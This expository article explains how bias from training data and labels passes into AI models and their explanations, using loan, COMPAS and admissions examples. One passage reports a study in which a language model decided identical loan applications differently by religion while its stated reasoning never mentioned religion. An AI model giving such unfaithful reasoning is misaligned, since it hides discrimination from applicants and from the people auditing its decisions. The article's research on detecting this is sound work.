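# Explainable AI and Bias: How Explanations Inherit, Hide or Amplify Bias from Training Data

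## Biased models and the methods used to explain them

Explainable AI is the field that develops ways for people to see how a machine-learning system arrives at its outputs. Lenders, employers and courts use such systems to make or inform decisions about loans, job interviews and bail, and many are too complicated to understand by inspection. Researchers and policymakers often propose using explanations to check whether these decisions are fair. *Mapping the Potential of Explainable AI for Fairness Along the AI Lifecycle* (Deck, Schomäcker and colleagues, 2024) describes the hope that a person who loses out because of skin colour, or a proxy for it, should be able to recognise this from the explanation.

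An explanation method works on a biased model, usually with the same biased data, and the people who read the explanation have biases too. So an explanation may expose a bias, but it may also hide it or make people more willing to act on it.

In statistics, "bias" means systematic error, as opposed to random error that averages out. Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues (2022) start from this meaning in *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. In ordinary speech, the word is an accusation. A descriptive sense works better for studying explanations, in which bias is a systematic difference in how a model treats or describes groups of people. Whether the difference is wrongful is a separate question. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) make the same separation in *Biases in the Blind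 Spot*. They look for attributes that systematically shift a language model's decisions, and leave the question of whether the shift is inappropriate to a later audit.

### A loan model and where its bias comes from

Suppose a bank wants to automate its personal loan decisions. Its records list each past borrower's inputs (income, debts, length of credit history, postcode, university attended) and outcome (whether they repaid). A learning algorithm uses these records to find a rule that predicts the outcome well from the inputs. This rule is the trained model. For each new applicant with inputs x, the model produces a score r(x) between 0 and 1, which estimates the probability of repayment. The bank approves everyone whose score exceeds a threshold t, say 0.5.

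The threshold for approving a loan is a business choice. *Classification*, a chapter of the fair machine learning textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, gives an example in which a bad loan loses six times what a good one earns. A bank in that position would break even at a repayment probability of 6/7, or about 0.86, and should refuse anyone below it.

One applicant scores 0.46, and the bank refuses her. She earns $31,000 a year, owes $14,000, has four years of credit history and graduated from a women's college.

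If the model is biased against applicants like her, the bias may come from the data. *A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Machine Learning* (Mehrabi, Morstatter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes many kinds of bias. Historical bias occurs when data accurately record an unequal world. If employers underpaid women, the bank's income figures are correct but still reflect that disadvantage. Representation bias comes from how someone drew the sample, for instance from a period when few women applied in their own names. Measurement bias arises when a recorded quantity is a poor proxy for what it is meant to measure. The survey's example is COMPAS, software that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, which treated prior arrests, including those of friends and family, as a sign of riskiness. Police patrol minority neighbourhoods more heavily, so the same conduct leads to more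 arrests there. Label bias occurs when the distorted quantity is the outcome the model learns to predict and the distortion differs between groups.

The learning algorithm can add bias of its own. Most algorithms minimise average error over everybody in the data, and a rule that fits a large group well and a small group badly can still have the lowest average error. Representing groups equally in the data does not always prevent a poor fit. Mehrabi and colleagues point to HbA1c, a blood measure that doctors use to diagnose diabetes. Its levels differ across ethnic groups and sexes in complicated ways, so a single model is unlikely to suit every group.

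The decision process around the model can also introduce bias. Somebody at the bank chooses what to predict, where to put the threshold and when a loan officer may overrule the score. The definition of default is also a convention. In the Federal Reserve data that *Classification* analyses, a borrower counts as having defaulted after falling 90 days behind on any one account, or after acquiring a public-record item or a new collection account. The process also affects what data the bank collects, because it observes repayment only from the people it approves. Schwartz and colleagues warn against relying on human oversight to catch such problems, because the biases of the people in charge are mostly implicit and being aware of them does not ensure control over them.

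Authors draw these boundaries in different places. Schwartz and colleagues, for example, put institutional practices and the historical data they produce into one "systemic" category. Research effort is also uneven. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025) found 34 papers that discuss bias in data and only 13 on bias from human decisions in requirements, design and user interaction. This gap may reflect what is easy to measure more than where harm arises.

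### Protected attributes and their proxies

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race, sex, age or religion, whose use in decisions is restricted by law or ethics. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids lenders to discriminate by race, color, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age. A proxy is an input that is not a protected attribute but is correlated with one. Postcode is a familiar proxy for race. Attendance at a women's college is a proxy for sex because nearly everyone who attended one is a woman, though most women did not attend one.

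The bank's model is directly biased if it uses sex as an input and gives women lower scores because of it, and indirectly biased if it doesn't use sex but gives lower scores to graduates of women's colleges. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) built loan models of both kinds for an experiment. They took applicant profiles from the lending website Prosper, added a gender or a university to each, and deliberately trained the models to disfavour women or graduates of women's colleges.

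*Classification* explains why a lender usually cannot avoid these problems by deleting the protected attribute. When the chapter was written, visiting Pinterest had a small correlation with being female in the United States. One such signal is almost useless for guessing a person's sex, but a browsing history contains many of them, and together they permit an accurate guess. If an engineer removes sex from a large set of inputs and retrains the model, the algorithm tends to find the redundant encoding of sex in the remaining inputs and learn essentially the same function. Even when removal works, it is not always desirable. The chapter gives the example of medication, which sometimes legitimately depends on race.

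The US legal terms disparate treatment and disparate impact correspond only loosely to direct and indirect bias. Disparate treatment means treating someone less favourably than similar people because of a protected characteristic, and disparate impact means that a neutral-looking practice disproportionately harms a protected group. The legal terms concern the decision-maker's grounds and the harm to the group, whereas direct and indirect bias concern which input produces the difference between groups. If a lender chose the college input to exclude women, the model would be indirectly biased, but the lender would have a disparate treatment problem.

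### Three measures on one set of approvals

Counting shows whether the bank's decisions differ by sex. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and the bank could find out who would repay, including among those it refused.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 75 | 50 |
| Would repay, and approved | 60 | 40 |
| Would not repay | 25 | 50 |
| Would not repay, but approved | 5 | 10 |
| Approval rate | 65% | 50% |
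| False positive rate | 20% | 20% |
| Positive predictive value | 92% | 80% |

Demographic parity requires equal rates of favourable decisions across groups. The bank does not meet it, because its rate is 65 per cent for one group and 50 per cent for the other. The ratio of the two rates is 0.77, and US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact in hiring.

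Judged by its error rates, the model treats men and women equally. For both sexes, the bank approves 20 per cent of applicants who would not repay (the false positive rate) and 80 per cent of those who would (the true positive rate).

The positive predictive value is the share of approved applicants who go on to repay, 60 out of 65 men and 40 out of 50 women. Here the groups differ again, and the arithmetic leaves the bank no way round it. If p is the share of a group that would repay, TPR the true positive rate and FPR the false positive rate, then

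PPV = TPR × p / (TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p)).

If TPR and FPR are the same for both sexes but p differs, PPV must also differ, unless the model approves no bad borrowers or no good ones. If the bank approved 65 women to achieve demographic parity, at least 15 of them would not repay, because only 50 women would, and the false positive rate for women would rise to at least 30 per cent.

The conflict also appears in real data. *Classification* uses Federal Reserve data from 2003 on the credit scores of 174,047 people. Thresholds that equalise approval rates across racial groups give the Black group a false positive rate more than three times that of the Asian group, while thresholds that maximise profit make creditworthy Asian applicants twice as likely to be approved as creditworthy Black applicants. The dispute over COMPAS involved the same kind of conflict. According to Deck and colleagues,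 the developer, Northpointe, had tested the software for equal predictive value, while the ProPublica journalists who criticised it tested for equal error rates.

In lending, analysts often label default as the "positive" outcome, so a false positive is a borrower who would have repaid but whom the bank refuses. The false positive rate and the predictive value both depend on the recorded outcome. If label bias has distorted the count of women who would repay, equal error rates based on that count do not show that the model is fair.

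None of the three measures shows why the approval rates differ. A lender's hostility and an inequality in the wider economy can produce identical figures. Explanations are supposed to show how the inputs led to the decision.

### What the refused applicant would learn

*Methods Overview*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's textbook on interpretable machine learning, distinguishes models that are interpretable by design from post hoc explanations. In the first case, the algorithm searches only among rules that a person can follow, such as short decision trees or weighted sums of a few inputs. Post hoc explanations come from applying a separate method after training a model without regard to readability.

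With a readable model, the refused applicant could read the actual rule rather than an approximation of it. A scorecard might show that she lost twelve points for her debts and five for her college, and that she fell four points short of passing. Readability comes in degrees, however, and Molnar would call only the very simplest models "entirely interpretable". He also notes that several models can predict about equally well but have different interpretations, so it is unclear which one to interpret.

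If the bank's model is too complex to read, its staff could compute a feature attribution, which assigns each input a number for its contribution to the prediction. These methods compare the applicant with a set of reference cases, called the background data. Suppose the average score in that set is 0.58. Her attribution might assign −0.07 to her debts, −0.05 to her university, −0.01 to her credit history and +0.01 to her income, which together account for the drop to 0.46. A widely used version, the Shapley value, averages an input's contribution over all the orders in which the inputs could be revealed. With different background data, such as approved applicants only, she would get different attributions.

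A surrogate is a simple model fitted to imitate a complex one. From a surrogate in the form of a small decision tree, a loan applicant might learn that the bank refuses people with debts above 40 per cent of income and less than five years of credit history. A surrogate's fidelity is how often, or how closely, it agrees with the original model. At 90 per cent fidelity, the tree disagrees with the bank's model on one applicant in ten, and she could be one of them. LIME, a popular method, fits a surrogate that imitates the model only for cases close to the one being explained.

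A counterfactual explanation states the smallest change to an applicant's inputs that would have changed the decision. For example, the bank would have approved her if her debts had been $9,000 instead of $14,000. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) sets out the standard formulation, in which a program looks for an altered applicant x′ that minimises λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′). The first term brings the model's output f(x′) close to the desired output y′, the second keeps the change from the original applicant x small, and λ sets the balance between them. Many answers may qualify. One could be "had you attended a mixed university", which would give her no recourse, meaning no practical ability to turn the refusal into an approval.

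Concept-based explanations describe a neural network's behaviour in terms people recognise, because the network's internal quantities have no ready names. If a network that scores loan applications also reads the applicant's covering letter, an analyst could collect some letters that describe irregular work and some that don't, then train a small classifier to distinguish the two groups using the network's internal activity. The analyst could then measure how the loan score responds as that activity shifts from one group towards the other. The applicant would learn that "irregular work" counted against her. The labelled letters are called the probe dataset, and the meaning of "irregular work" in the explanation depends on who chose them.

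Finally, the bank might give the whole application to a language model that produces text before its answer. This written reasoning, or chain of thought, is the easiest explanation to read. It might include a sentence such as "Her debts are too high for her income." Arcuschin and colleagues treat this text as a model output that can be monitored, not as a true account of the model's internal computation.

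There is no sharp line between reading a model directly and explaining it afterwards. Molnar points out that multiplying each input of a linear model by its coefficient and subtracting the average effect gives Shapley values, which are also used as a post hoc attribution method. For complex models, he distinguishes counterfactuals from attributions. A counterfactual shows the model's actual output for a changed input, and anyone can check it by running the model. An attribution is itself a kind of model on top of the model, which makes it less suitable for justifying a high-stakes decision.

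### How an explanation can be related to a bias

In the simplest case, the explanation shows the bias. If sex is an input and the attribution gives it −0.05, the applicant has something to object to. To find out whether a method shows bias reliably, researchers need a model whose bias they already know, usually because they put it there. Goyal and colleagues used such a model, and their participants tended to notice unfairness when gender was among the inputs. But an attribution of zero for sex doesn't show that a model is fair, because the model may use the applicant's college as a proxy. Deck and colleagues argue that highlighting sensitive inputs reveals little about fairness, both because such proxies exist and because the legitimacy of using a sensitive input depends on the case.

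An explanation can also omit the bias. Arcuschin and colleagues present two loan applications with identical finances that differ only in one sentence about religious affiliation. The language model Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one and approved the other. Its written reasoning never cited religion, and described the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern in one case and as outweighed by creditworthiness in the other. Reading either text alone would not have revealed the bias. Detecting it requires changing the attribute, holding everything else fixed, and checking whether the decision changes while the stated reasons omit the attribute.

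An explanation may also show bias in a form that looks neutral. "University: −0.05" is true of the bank's model, but a reader who does not know that the university is a women's college will read it as a judgement about education. The evidence of bias is the correlation between the input and the group, which lies outside the model. Goyal and colleagues found that explanations alone did not help people detect bias that operated through the university. Participants became more aware of it when the researchers disclosed both the model's bias and the link between university and gender.

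Explanations can also describe a model less accurately for some groups than for others. Popoola and Sheppard attribute this partly to sparse data on minorities, which tends to make a simple local approximation fit the model worse. Average fidelity over all applicants can hide this gap, so an auditor has to compute fidelity for each group. Popoola and Sheppard also consider explanations that differ between groups when the decisions do not. In their hypothetical case, two applicants who are identical except for group both get credit, but the explanation gives debt a larger negative weight for one and income a larger positive weight for the other. They propose that among people with the same task-relevant inputs, the distribution of explanations should not depend on group. This standard is clear once someone has decided which inputs are task-relevant, with proxies excluded, but the bank and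 the applicant would disagree about whether the college input qualifies.

Finally, an explanation can make a biased prediction more persuasive to its reader, whatever it discloses. In the experiment by Goyal and colleagues, explanations tended to increase participants' agreement with the model's biased predictions. This happened whether the bias was direct or indirect, and so even where participants had recognised the unfairness. Only comparing the decisions people make with and without explanations can detect this effect; asking them how fair the model seems cannot. A bank's attribution method could therefore be equally accurate for men and women and list every input the model uses, yet its loan officers could still overrule fewer unfair refusals when they see the explanations.

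## How bias enters a model, and why a readable model keeps it

Courts that use risk scores want to know whether a defendant will commit another offence, but their records show only whether the police arrested him for one. Label bias starts with this difference. It can pass from the records into the model, and then into an explanation, even if no one makes a mistake.

### From the offence to the explanation

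Suppose two neighbourhoods, Millbrook and Eastfield, each have 1,000 released defendants, and 30 per cent of each group commit an offence within two years. Police patrol Millbrook more heavily, so 60 per cent of offences there lead to an arrest, against 40 per cent in Eastfield. For simplicity, suppose also that each offender commits one offence and that police never arrest an innocent person. The records then contain 180 arrests for Millbrook and 120 for Eastfield, or 18 and 12 per cent of the defendants.

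An algorithm that learns from these records alone will give a Millbrook resident a risk of 0.18 and an Eastfield resident a risk of 0.12. A feature attribution that compares the two will attribute the difference of 0.06 to neighbourhood. This describes the model correctly but is wrong about who commits offences, because residents of both neighbourhoods offend at the same rate.

The 0.18 is correct as a prediction of arrest, and the six points correctly reflect where the police spend their time. The error is in reading the output as a prediction of reoffending. It began when somebody labeled a column of arrests "reoffended", probably years before anyone asked for an explanation.

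The usual checks will not find this bias. If an analyst tests the model on fresh cases from the same police records, 18 per cent of the Millbrook group will again have an arrest, and the model will look calibrated. Ten times as much data would only make the wrong figure more precise. Dividing 0.18 by 0.6 gives the true rate, but the 0.6 has to come from outside the records, because the police would record the same 18 per cent if 36 per cent of people offended and half of the offences led to arrest.

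Data on reoffending can contain many errors because many crimes go unsolved. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, cites FBI figures that put police clearance rates at 46 per cent for violent crimes and 19.4 per cent for property crimes. Some people recorded as not reoffending therefore did reoffend, and she warns that tests of a risk score's fairness may mislead if the police catch one group more often than another.

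Label bias also occurs outside policing. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, give the example of a model that predicts a patient's future healthcare spending as a stand-in for medical need. White patients spend more on average than equally sick Black patients, so the model underestimates Black patients' need. An explanation citing low past spending would be accurate and look reasonable.

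### Samples, proxies and what training adds

Even correct labels can mislead if the sample doesn't represent the people being scored, or if one scale is used for groups that differ. The COMPAS risk score shows the second problem. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016) reports that among defendants in Broward County, Florida, 61.2 per cent of the men rated high risk reoffended within two years, but only 47.5 per cent of the women. The developer offered a separate test for women, which the county did not use. An explanation of a woman's high score could list every factor correctly and still leave out that the same score means less risk for her than for a man.

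Auditors' samples can also contain errors. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a processing error had left too large a share of reoffenders in one of ProPublica's datasets. The two-year reoffending rate in that dataset was 45.1 per cent, but the corrected rate is 36.2 per cent. The error barely changed the false positive and false negative rates, but it distorted the predictive values, which depend on how common reoffending is.

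Proxies carry label bias past the obvious remedy. Suppose the analysts delete the neighbourhood from the inputs and keep the number of previous arrests. Someone who has committed five offences will on average have three arrests on record in Millbrook and two in Eastfield. The same patrols have distorted the input and the outcome in the same direction, so previous arrests will look like an excellent predictor. (Attribution methods differ in how they divide the credit between inputs that move together like this.)

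The best-known case in hiring is Amazon's experimental program for rating CVs. Reuters reported in 2018 that the company had abandoned the program, which it had trained on a decade of applications, most of them from men. The program marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". Most accounts blame biased hiring decisions in the training data, but Isley and colleagues point out another possible cause. If the data leave out a job-relevant quality that is correlated with gender, a model will use signs of gender as a substitute for it, even when the labels are unbiased. The first cause calls for better labels and the second for better inputs, but an explanation that shows a penalty on "women's" is consistent with both.

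Training can also enlarge a bias. Suppose a court flags everyone whose predicted risk exceeds 15 per cent. The model has only reproduced a six-point difference in the records, but the court now flags everyone in Millbrook and no one in Eastfield. Classifiers that must choose one answer can enlarge a bias in a similar way, because the safest guess for an ambiguous image is whichever answer was more common in training.

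Zhao, Wang and colleagues measured bias amplification in *Men Also Like Shopping* (2017). In their training photographs, 33 per cent of the people cooking were men, but the trained model identified a man in only 16 per cent of cooking scenes. Wang and Russakovsky, in *Directional Bias Amplification* (2021), separated two errors that the earlier measure had combined: guessing the activity from the person's gender and guessing the gender from the activity. For *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (2022), Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues built an artificial image task in which they could control the amount of bias. They found that amplification varied with the model's size, accuracy and training data, and appeared mainly when group membership was easier to recognise than what the model had to predict. An explanation of a single prediction cannot reveal amplification, because detecting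 it requires comparing rates over many predictions.

The decisions then produce the next round of data. If the police respond to the scores by moving patrols, so that 70 per cent of offences in Millbrook and 30 per cent in Eastfield lead to arrest, the new records will show 21 per cent and 9 per cent. After retraining, the attribution for living in Millbrook will have risen from six points to twelve, though nobody's conduct has changed. An auditor who compared the two explanations might conclude that crime in Millbrook had risen.

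### COMPAS and two tests that cannot both be passed

ProPublica obtained its COMPAS scores through a public records request and matched them with court records. Scores run from 1 to 10, and the journalists treated anything above 4 as a prediction of reoffending, which they defined as a new arrest within two years. A false positive is a person who scored above 4 but had no new arrest in that time. The miss rate is the share of people with a new arrest whom COMPAS had rated low risk.

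| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| New arrest within two years | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| Miss rate | 28% | 48% |
| Predictive value of a higher score | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica based its charge of bias on COMPAS's false positives and false negatives. Black defendants who were not arrested again were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been labelled higher risk. Northpointe, the developer (now Equivant), defended the tool on its predictive value. Among people COMPAS rated higher risk, about the same share of each race was arrested again, so a judge could read the score the same way for everyone.

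The figures on both sides are correct, and Chouldechova shows why a score could hardly have satisfied both. Her formula is the one from the loan example, rearranged, with p now standing for the share of a group that reoffends and FNR for the miss rate, which is 1 − TPR:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

Suppose a score has a predictive value of 0.6 and a miss rate of 0.35 in both groups, and the groups reoffend at rates of 50 and 40 per cent. The false positive rate is then about 43 per cent for the first group (1 × 0.667 × 0.65) and about 29 per cent for the second (0.667 × 0.667 × 0.65), a difference due entirely to the unequal base rates.

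Which test matters more depends on what happens to people who score high. If a court gives twelve months to every defendant above the cutoff and nothing to the rest, Chouldechova's proof shows that the average sentences of black and white defendants who will not reoffend differ by twelve months times the difference in false positive rates. At ProPublica's rates, that is about two and a half months. The argument changes when a high score brings extra help instead of punishment.

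A court could try to bring the black false positive rate down to the white one, but Chouldechova calculates that doing so while keeping predictive value equal for both races would mean missing around 70 per cent of black reoffenders. She thinks it may be better, at least in some cases, to give up equal predictive value, for instance by setting different cutoffs for different groups.

Both camps, however, took p from arrest records. The true offending rates in Millbrook and Eastfield are the same, so a score could in principle have equal predictive values and equal error rates in both, but the recorded rates of 18 and 12 per cent would make this look impossible. Nobody has shown that unequal recording produced the gap between 51 and 39 per cent in Broward County, but the theorem does not rule this out, since it holds for any outcome used.

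### What outsiders could infer about a secret formula

Besides comparing error rates, ProPublica tested whether race was behind the COMPAS scores. It fitted a regression that predicted whether a defendant would score above 4 from race, age, sex, previous offences, the severity of the charge and later reoffending. With the other factors held constant, black defendants were 45 per cent more likely than white defendants to score above 4. The regression was in effect an explanation of COMPAS by people who could not see its formula.

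Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) disputed it in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*. They started from the developer's guide for practitioners, which gives the score for violent reoffending as a weighted sum of the defendant's age, age at first arrest, history of violence, education and work, and history of noncompliance. The guide does not disclose the weights. The researchers also lacked most of the questionnaire, including all twelve items on education and work and all ten on substance abuse, which is used in the general score.

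They worked around the missing items by assuming that every input except the two age terms can only raise the score. The lowest score at each age should then belong to someone with no other risk factors, so the lower edge of a plot of scores against age should show the contribution of age alone. That edge would be a straight line if the guide's formula were exact, but it bends. For the general score, they estimate that each additional year of age lowers the score by 0.056 points up to about age 33, by 0.032 points from then until 50, and by 0.021 points after that.

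This matters for race because black defendants in the data are younger, with a median age of 27 against 33 for white defendants. A regression that models age wrongly can attribute the error to race. ProPublica's published regression uses three age bands (under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45), not the linear effect of age that Rudin and colleagues say it assumed. But both medians fall in the middle band, and the estimated curve changes by about a third of a point between them, a difference the regression could only attribute to something other than age.

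The researchers then subtracted the age curve from each score and trained several algorithms to predict the remainder, with and without race as an input. Including race reduced the best algorithm's typical error only slightly, from 0.520 to 0.506 points. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are taken into account.

That may be so, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. A small drop in average error can accompany a noticeable gap between groups. If the whole drop came from a constant difference between two equally large groups, that difference would be about 0.24 points, roughly the effect of four years of age on a young defendant's score. Near-equal accuracy without race could also mean that other inputs acted as proxies for it. Rudin and colleagues acknowledge that their hypotheses about the formula cannot be verified without the developer.

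*Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020) quotes the developer's eventual reply. Northpointe called the equation in its guide an informal description and said that discussing transformations of the variables was beyond the guide's scope, so the bent curve remains possible. It also disclosed that COMPAS counts arrests, a definition that only the company had known. The researchers, working from outside, had counted charges, and this error undercut one of their more surprising results, that the general score hardly depended on criminal history. When they redid the work with arrests, a clearer relationship began to appear.

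The secrecy also harms individuals. Rudin and colleagues found people with long criminal records who had the lowest possible score for violence, including one with 40 previous charges, armed robbery among them. They could not tell whether a clerk had mistyped something or the formula had worked as designed. They also describe a prisoner who found an error in his COMPAS form after the authorities had refused him parole. He could not get the decision changed because he could not show that the error had affected his score. Since the Wisconsin supreme court's 2016 ruling in the Loomis case, the report that a judge in the state receives before sentencing must carry a warning that the developer has kept the weighting of factors secret. Northpointe says that every agency using its instruments has full access to the scoring process, but defendants do not have that access.

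### A model short enough to read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that courts, hospitals and lenders should not use a model that is too complicated for people to read, or that its owner keeps secret, and then rely on a second model to explain it. If the second model matched the first perfectly, there would be no need for the first. If it does not, some of its explanations are wrong and nobody knows which. The second model may also rely on different inputs. Most models that predict reoffending use age and criminal history but not race. Since these are correlated with race, a second model could use race to produce nearly the same scores. A defendant would then be told that the original model predicts his arrest because he is black, even though it does not use race.

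The standard objection is that readable models predict less well. Rudin calls this a myth for data made up of meaningful columns, such as age or number of convictions, and COMPAS supplies her best evidence. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, describe an algorithm called CORELS, which Rudin helped to develop. It searches for a short list of if-then rules that minimises

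share of cases misclassified + λ × number of rules.

With λ at 0.005, a further rule has to reduce the error by at least half a percentage point to earn its place. The number of possible lists is enormous, so the program computes, for each unfinished list, the lowest total that any completion could reach, and discards the list if a better one is already in hand. When nothing is left to try, the surviving list is provably the best of its kind on the training data. Run on the records of 6,907 people from Broward County, it produced lists like this one:

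1. If the defendant is 18 to 20 and male, predict a new arrest.
2. Otherwise, if he or she is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict a new arrest.
3. Otherwise, if there are more than three prior offences, predict a new arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no new arrest.

In tests on people whose records had not been used in the search, such lists were right 66.5 per cent of the time and COMPAS 66.0 per cent. Predicting "no new arrest" for everybody would have been right about 54 per cent of the time. When a study in the journal *Science Advances* found that COMPAS and a rival method were almost equally accurate, Equivant welcomed the result in its *Official Response to Science Advances* as further confirmation that COMPAS predicts well. Rudin sees such parity as a reason to do without COMPAS. She proposes banning unreadable models for certain high-stakes decisions where a readable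 one performs as well, or at least requiring sellers to report how well a readable one does.

Readers can see at a glance that the rule list does not use race, which answers the question that occupied ProPublica and its critics. Angelino and colleagues included race as a possible input, but none of the best lists used it. Yet when they computed error rates by race, the gaps were almost the same as for COMPAS, with many more false positives among black defendants and more false negatives among white defendants. They attribute this to age and criminal history. Black defendants in the data were younger and had an average of 4.4 past crimes on record, compared with 2.6 for white defendants. Rudin and colleagues found a milder version of the pattern with a single rule that predicts a new arrest for anyone aged 24 or under. Its false positive rate was about ten percentage points higher for black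 defendants.

A reader of the list therefore knows exactly why the gaps arise, which no reader of a COMPAS report does. People can then argue in public about whether gaps that arise from age and past offences are fair. Rudin and colleagues claim no more than this for transparency, and they do not recommend using the list.

The list helps much less against label bias. Its third rule applies to people with more than three arrests. Suppose one person has committed six offences in Millbrook, where each offence independently has a 60 per cent chance of leading to arrest, and another has committed six in Eastfield, where the chance is 40 per cent. The first has a 54 per cent chance of having more than three arrests on record, compared with 18 per cent for the second. Anybody can check that the court applied the same rule correctly to both, but the rule is three times as likely to apply to the first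 person. The prediction is then compared with later arrests, which the same patrols make.

A reader could not detect this from the four lines. Readable rules do help people spot inputs that look out of place. Rudin mentions a neural network for reading X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable", which describes the type of machine, not the patient's anatomy. A reader who saw that word in a list of rules would object. But "more than three prior offences" looks like something a court should consider, and a reader would need to know something about policing in the county to doubt it.

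Readers can just as easily miss what sample a readable rule was learned from. Angelino and colleagues also used CORELS on stops by the New York police, to predict whether officers would find a weapon. One of the resulting lists has two rules and predicts a weapon if the officer gave a suspicious object as the reason for the stop, or if the stop took place on transit authority property. The data covered 325,800 stops, and officers found a weapon in about 3 per cent of them. But it included only stops in which officers had chosen to frisk or search the person, so it is unknown what the people they let go without a frisk or search were carrying.

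A better argument for readable models is that they help people repair the data. Rudin describes a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. Switching algorithms changed performance by at most 1 per cent, but reading the models, finding errors in the records and reprocessing the data improved it significantly. Readable models could help in a similar way in criminal justice, where someone who sees "prior offences" in a rule can ask whether it counts arrests or convictions. Rudin and colleagues agree with one of their commentators that convictions would be the better measure, but they did not have complete conviction data. Even complete conviction data would leave out offences that police never detected.

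Label bias also weakens the test Rudin would use to choose between models. The 66.5 and 66.0 per cent figures both measure agreement with arrest records. If those records are biased, a model can score higher by reproducing the bias more closely, and more detailed inputs help it do so.

### Readable inputs as a remedy

Isley and colleagues based a method on this last observation. They used 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy, which admissions officers had scored from 4 to 20, and treated these scores as the truth. They then biased the scores by adding a random amount, averaging b points, to each man's score and subtracting such an amount from each woman's, with b ranging from 0 to 2.5. Because they knew how much bias they had added, they could measure how much of it the model reproduced.

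Their first models used text embeddings, the long lists of numbers into which a language system converts a document. A program can predict from these numbers, but no individual number has a meaning that a person could name. To measure bias the researchers rewrote each application in a male and a female version, changing names, pronouns, titles and the like, and compared the model's scores for the two. They proved that under their assumptions

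bias of the model = bias without corrupted labels + 2b × g,

where g is how much the rewriting shifts the estimated probability that the applicant is a man. For the embeddings g was 0.91, close to its maximum of 1. With b at 1, the corrupted labels alone would thus give the male version of an application an extra 1.8 points. As b rose to 2.5, a policy of admitting the top fifth of applicants by predicted score ended up admitting practically no women.

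Neutralising names, pronouns and other gender cues before computing the embeddings only partly hid gender. Using the original embeddings, a model could tell a randomly chosen man from a randomly chosen woman 99.6 per cent of the time. With the cues neutralised, it still succeeded 81.3 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

The alternative was to start from what ought to count. The team worked with admissions staff to draw up 396 measures that officers consider important, including coursework, grades, work experience and the content of recommendation letters. A language model scored every application on each measure, and the researchers trained the predictor only on these scores, which they call a rubric embedding. A model using this embedding could tell men from women only 61.7 per cent of the time. Changing the apparent gender of an application barely changed its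 predicted score, and at every level of injected bias the rubric models selected the most gender-balanced class and the one with the highest true scores.

The comparison of errors is directly relevant to Rudin's test. The embedding models and the models given both kinds of input were more accurate than the rubric models when measured against the corrupted scores, but less accurate when measured against the original scores. An institution would normally have only the corrupted scores, so if it chose by accuracy, it would have picked the more biased model.

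The experiment also gave an example of the second explanation for Amazon's program. With uncorrupted scores, the embedding model was biased against men by 0.64 points (± 0.56), although the researchers found no significant gender gap in the officers' scores after adjusting for the rubric. They attribute this to the embeddings missing some relevant information that is correlated with gender, so the model uses gender as a proxy for it.

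There are reasons to be careful with the favourable results. The officers whose scores served as the truth also helped write the rubric, so it is not very surprising that the rubric recovers those scores well. The injected bias depended only on gender, which is the kind of bias that a rubric without gender is best placed to block. In a further simulation, the researchers made the labels reward degrees in economics, business and engineering, fields in which most of the students were men. The rubric included field of study, and the model learned to overvalue it. The rubric models still passed the test of swapped genders and still admitted more balanced classes than the embedding models, but the quality of the admitted class fell as the reward grew.

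The court in Millbrook is in that position. Almost any rubric for predicting reoffending would include previous arrests, so the distortion is in the input as well as the label. A rubric can keep a model from using the chess club as an input, but correcting an arrest count requires finding out how many offences the police missed, and where.

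## Feature attribution and inputs that stand in for race or sex

When the analysts deleted neighbourhood from the arrest model, previous arrests took over much of its role. Anyone using feature attribution to explain such a model has to decide how to divide credit between inputs that carry much of the same information. The usual rule is the Shapley value, which has two versions. For the same model and person, one version may give sex or race no credit while the other gives it a large share.

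### One formula and two ways to fill the gaps

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, describe how researchers adapted it to models. The inputs become the players and the model's output becomes the payoff. Let v(S) be the output one would expect when only the inputs in the set S are known. With n inputs in all, the attribution to input i is

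φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i. The second bracket is the change in expected output when i becomes known. The first is the share of all orderings in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. The attributions add up to the difference between this person's output and the average output.

This is the only division of credit in which inputs that always contribute equally get equal credit, an input that never contributes gets none, and an input's credit in the sum of two games equals the sum of its credits in each game.

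The formula leaves open what v(S) should be. A model cannot run with half its inputs missing, so the analyst has to fill in the unknown ones. The interventional version draws them from the background data without regard to the known inputs. The conditional version draws them only from people who share the known values:

interventional: v(S) = average of f(x_S, X_rest), with X_rest drawn independently of x_S

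conditional: v(S) = average of f(X) among people with X_S = x_S.

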